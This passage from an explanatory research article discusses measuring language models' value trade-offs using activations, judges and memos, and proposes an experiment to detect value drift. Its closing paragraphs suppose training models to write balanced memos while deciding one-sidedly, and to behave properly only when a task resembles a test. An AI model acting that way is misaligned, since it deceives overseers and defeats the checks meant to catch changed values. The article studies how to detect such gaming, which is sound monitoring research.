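The activations were most useful before the model had written anything, when the word-counting classifier had only the request and the priority rule. Once the classifier could also use the answer, it predicted almost as well as the activations did. Word counting is also a weak baseline, and a trained coder or a good language model might do better. These results cover only three pairs of values, and for each pair the researchers used some of the judge's verdicts to tune the prediction.

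The method was much weaker on conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy, partly because the judge often found no clear winner. In one model, the axis ranked those two correctly in only 55% of repeated samples, barely better than chance. The axis seems mainly to separate helpfulness and respect for people's choices from all the values that might limit them. So it might detect that a model has become more cautious, but not that privacy had displaced fairness.

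The single axis doesn't mean that the models have a single value, just as ranking students by their total exam marks doesn't mean that the exam tested only one skill. Che and Wu's method measures which of two values takes priority in a particular conflict. Someone has to specify those two values, and the method doesn't measure the breadth of values a model holds.

The axis seems to play some part in how the models decide. Pushing one model's activations along it moved the difference between the judge's scores for the two values by an average of 42.8 points in the intended direction, compared with 3.2 points for random pushes.

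Activations might also show whether to believe a model's account of its reasons. Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose about equally well, but only one could state its weights accurately. They then measured how far each model relied on the same parts of its training when deciding and when describing its decision. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. If the same were true of memos, a developer could check whether the reasons in them were connected to the decision without judging the reasons.

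### A proposed experiment

None of these studies compares prose, choices and activations on the same change in values. Researchers could do so by extending the experiment suggested earlier, with safety-only, balanced and terse copies of one model. The extended version, which is also only a proposal, goes like this:

1. Make many copies of one model and train each on decisions that follow known weights. Safety always has a weight of 1.0. Trade has a weight of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.05 or 0, depending on the copy. Reward only the decisions, and save each copy at regular intervals.
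2. Train a comparison group that keeps the weight of 0.8 but changes in other ways. Some copies become terser, some choose more consistently, and some refuse a new class of dangerous requests.
3. Have every saved copy write memos and make new choices. Certified coders score the memos blind for dialectical complexity. Logistic regression gives the exchange rate, and a reading fitted to the original model's activations gives a third measure.
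4. Use half of the comparison group to set a threshold for each measure, so that it raises a false alarm for 5% of copies. Use the other half to check that rate.
5. For each measure, find the smallest fall in the trade weight that it detects in at least 80% of copies, and how early in training it does so.

The comparison group has to be large. If a measure raised no false alarms among 20 copies, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. If it raised none among 100, the rate is unlikely to be above 3%.

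If the test resembled the training, measuring choices would have an unfair advantage over examining memos or activations. The test should therefore cover other subjects, such as library hours and playgrounds, and include long tasks in which the model acts instead of answering questions. If the model gave trade less weight only in decisions about streets, the training would have taught it a narrow habit, and there would be no general change to find in the memos or activations.

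Researchers should then make the test harder. They could reward some copies for writing balanced memos while making one-sided decisions, which would probably make the complexity score unreliable. They could train others to weigh trade properly in anything that looks like a test but ignore it in long tasks. A questionnaire would not detect this, and it would be useful to know whether measuring activations would.

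Reading the memos might still reveal changes that a choice test misses, because the test covers only the values its designers thought of. Suppose the training also removed any concern for elderly residents who can't walk far. If no test question involved them, the fitted weights would stay the same, but a reader might notice that the memos no longer mentioned the bus stop. The researchers could test this by having a separate team narrow one value in some of the copies without telling the test designers or memo readers which one.
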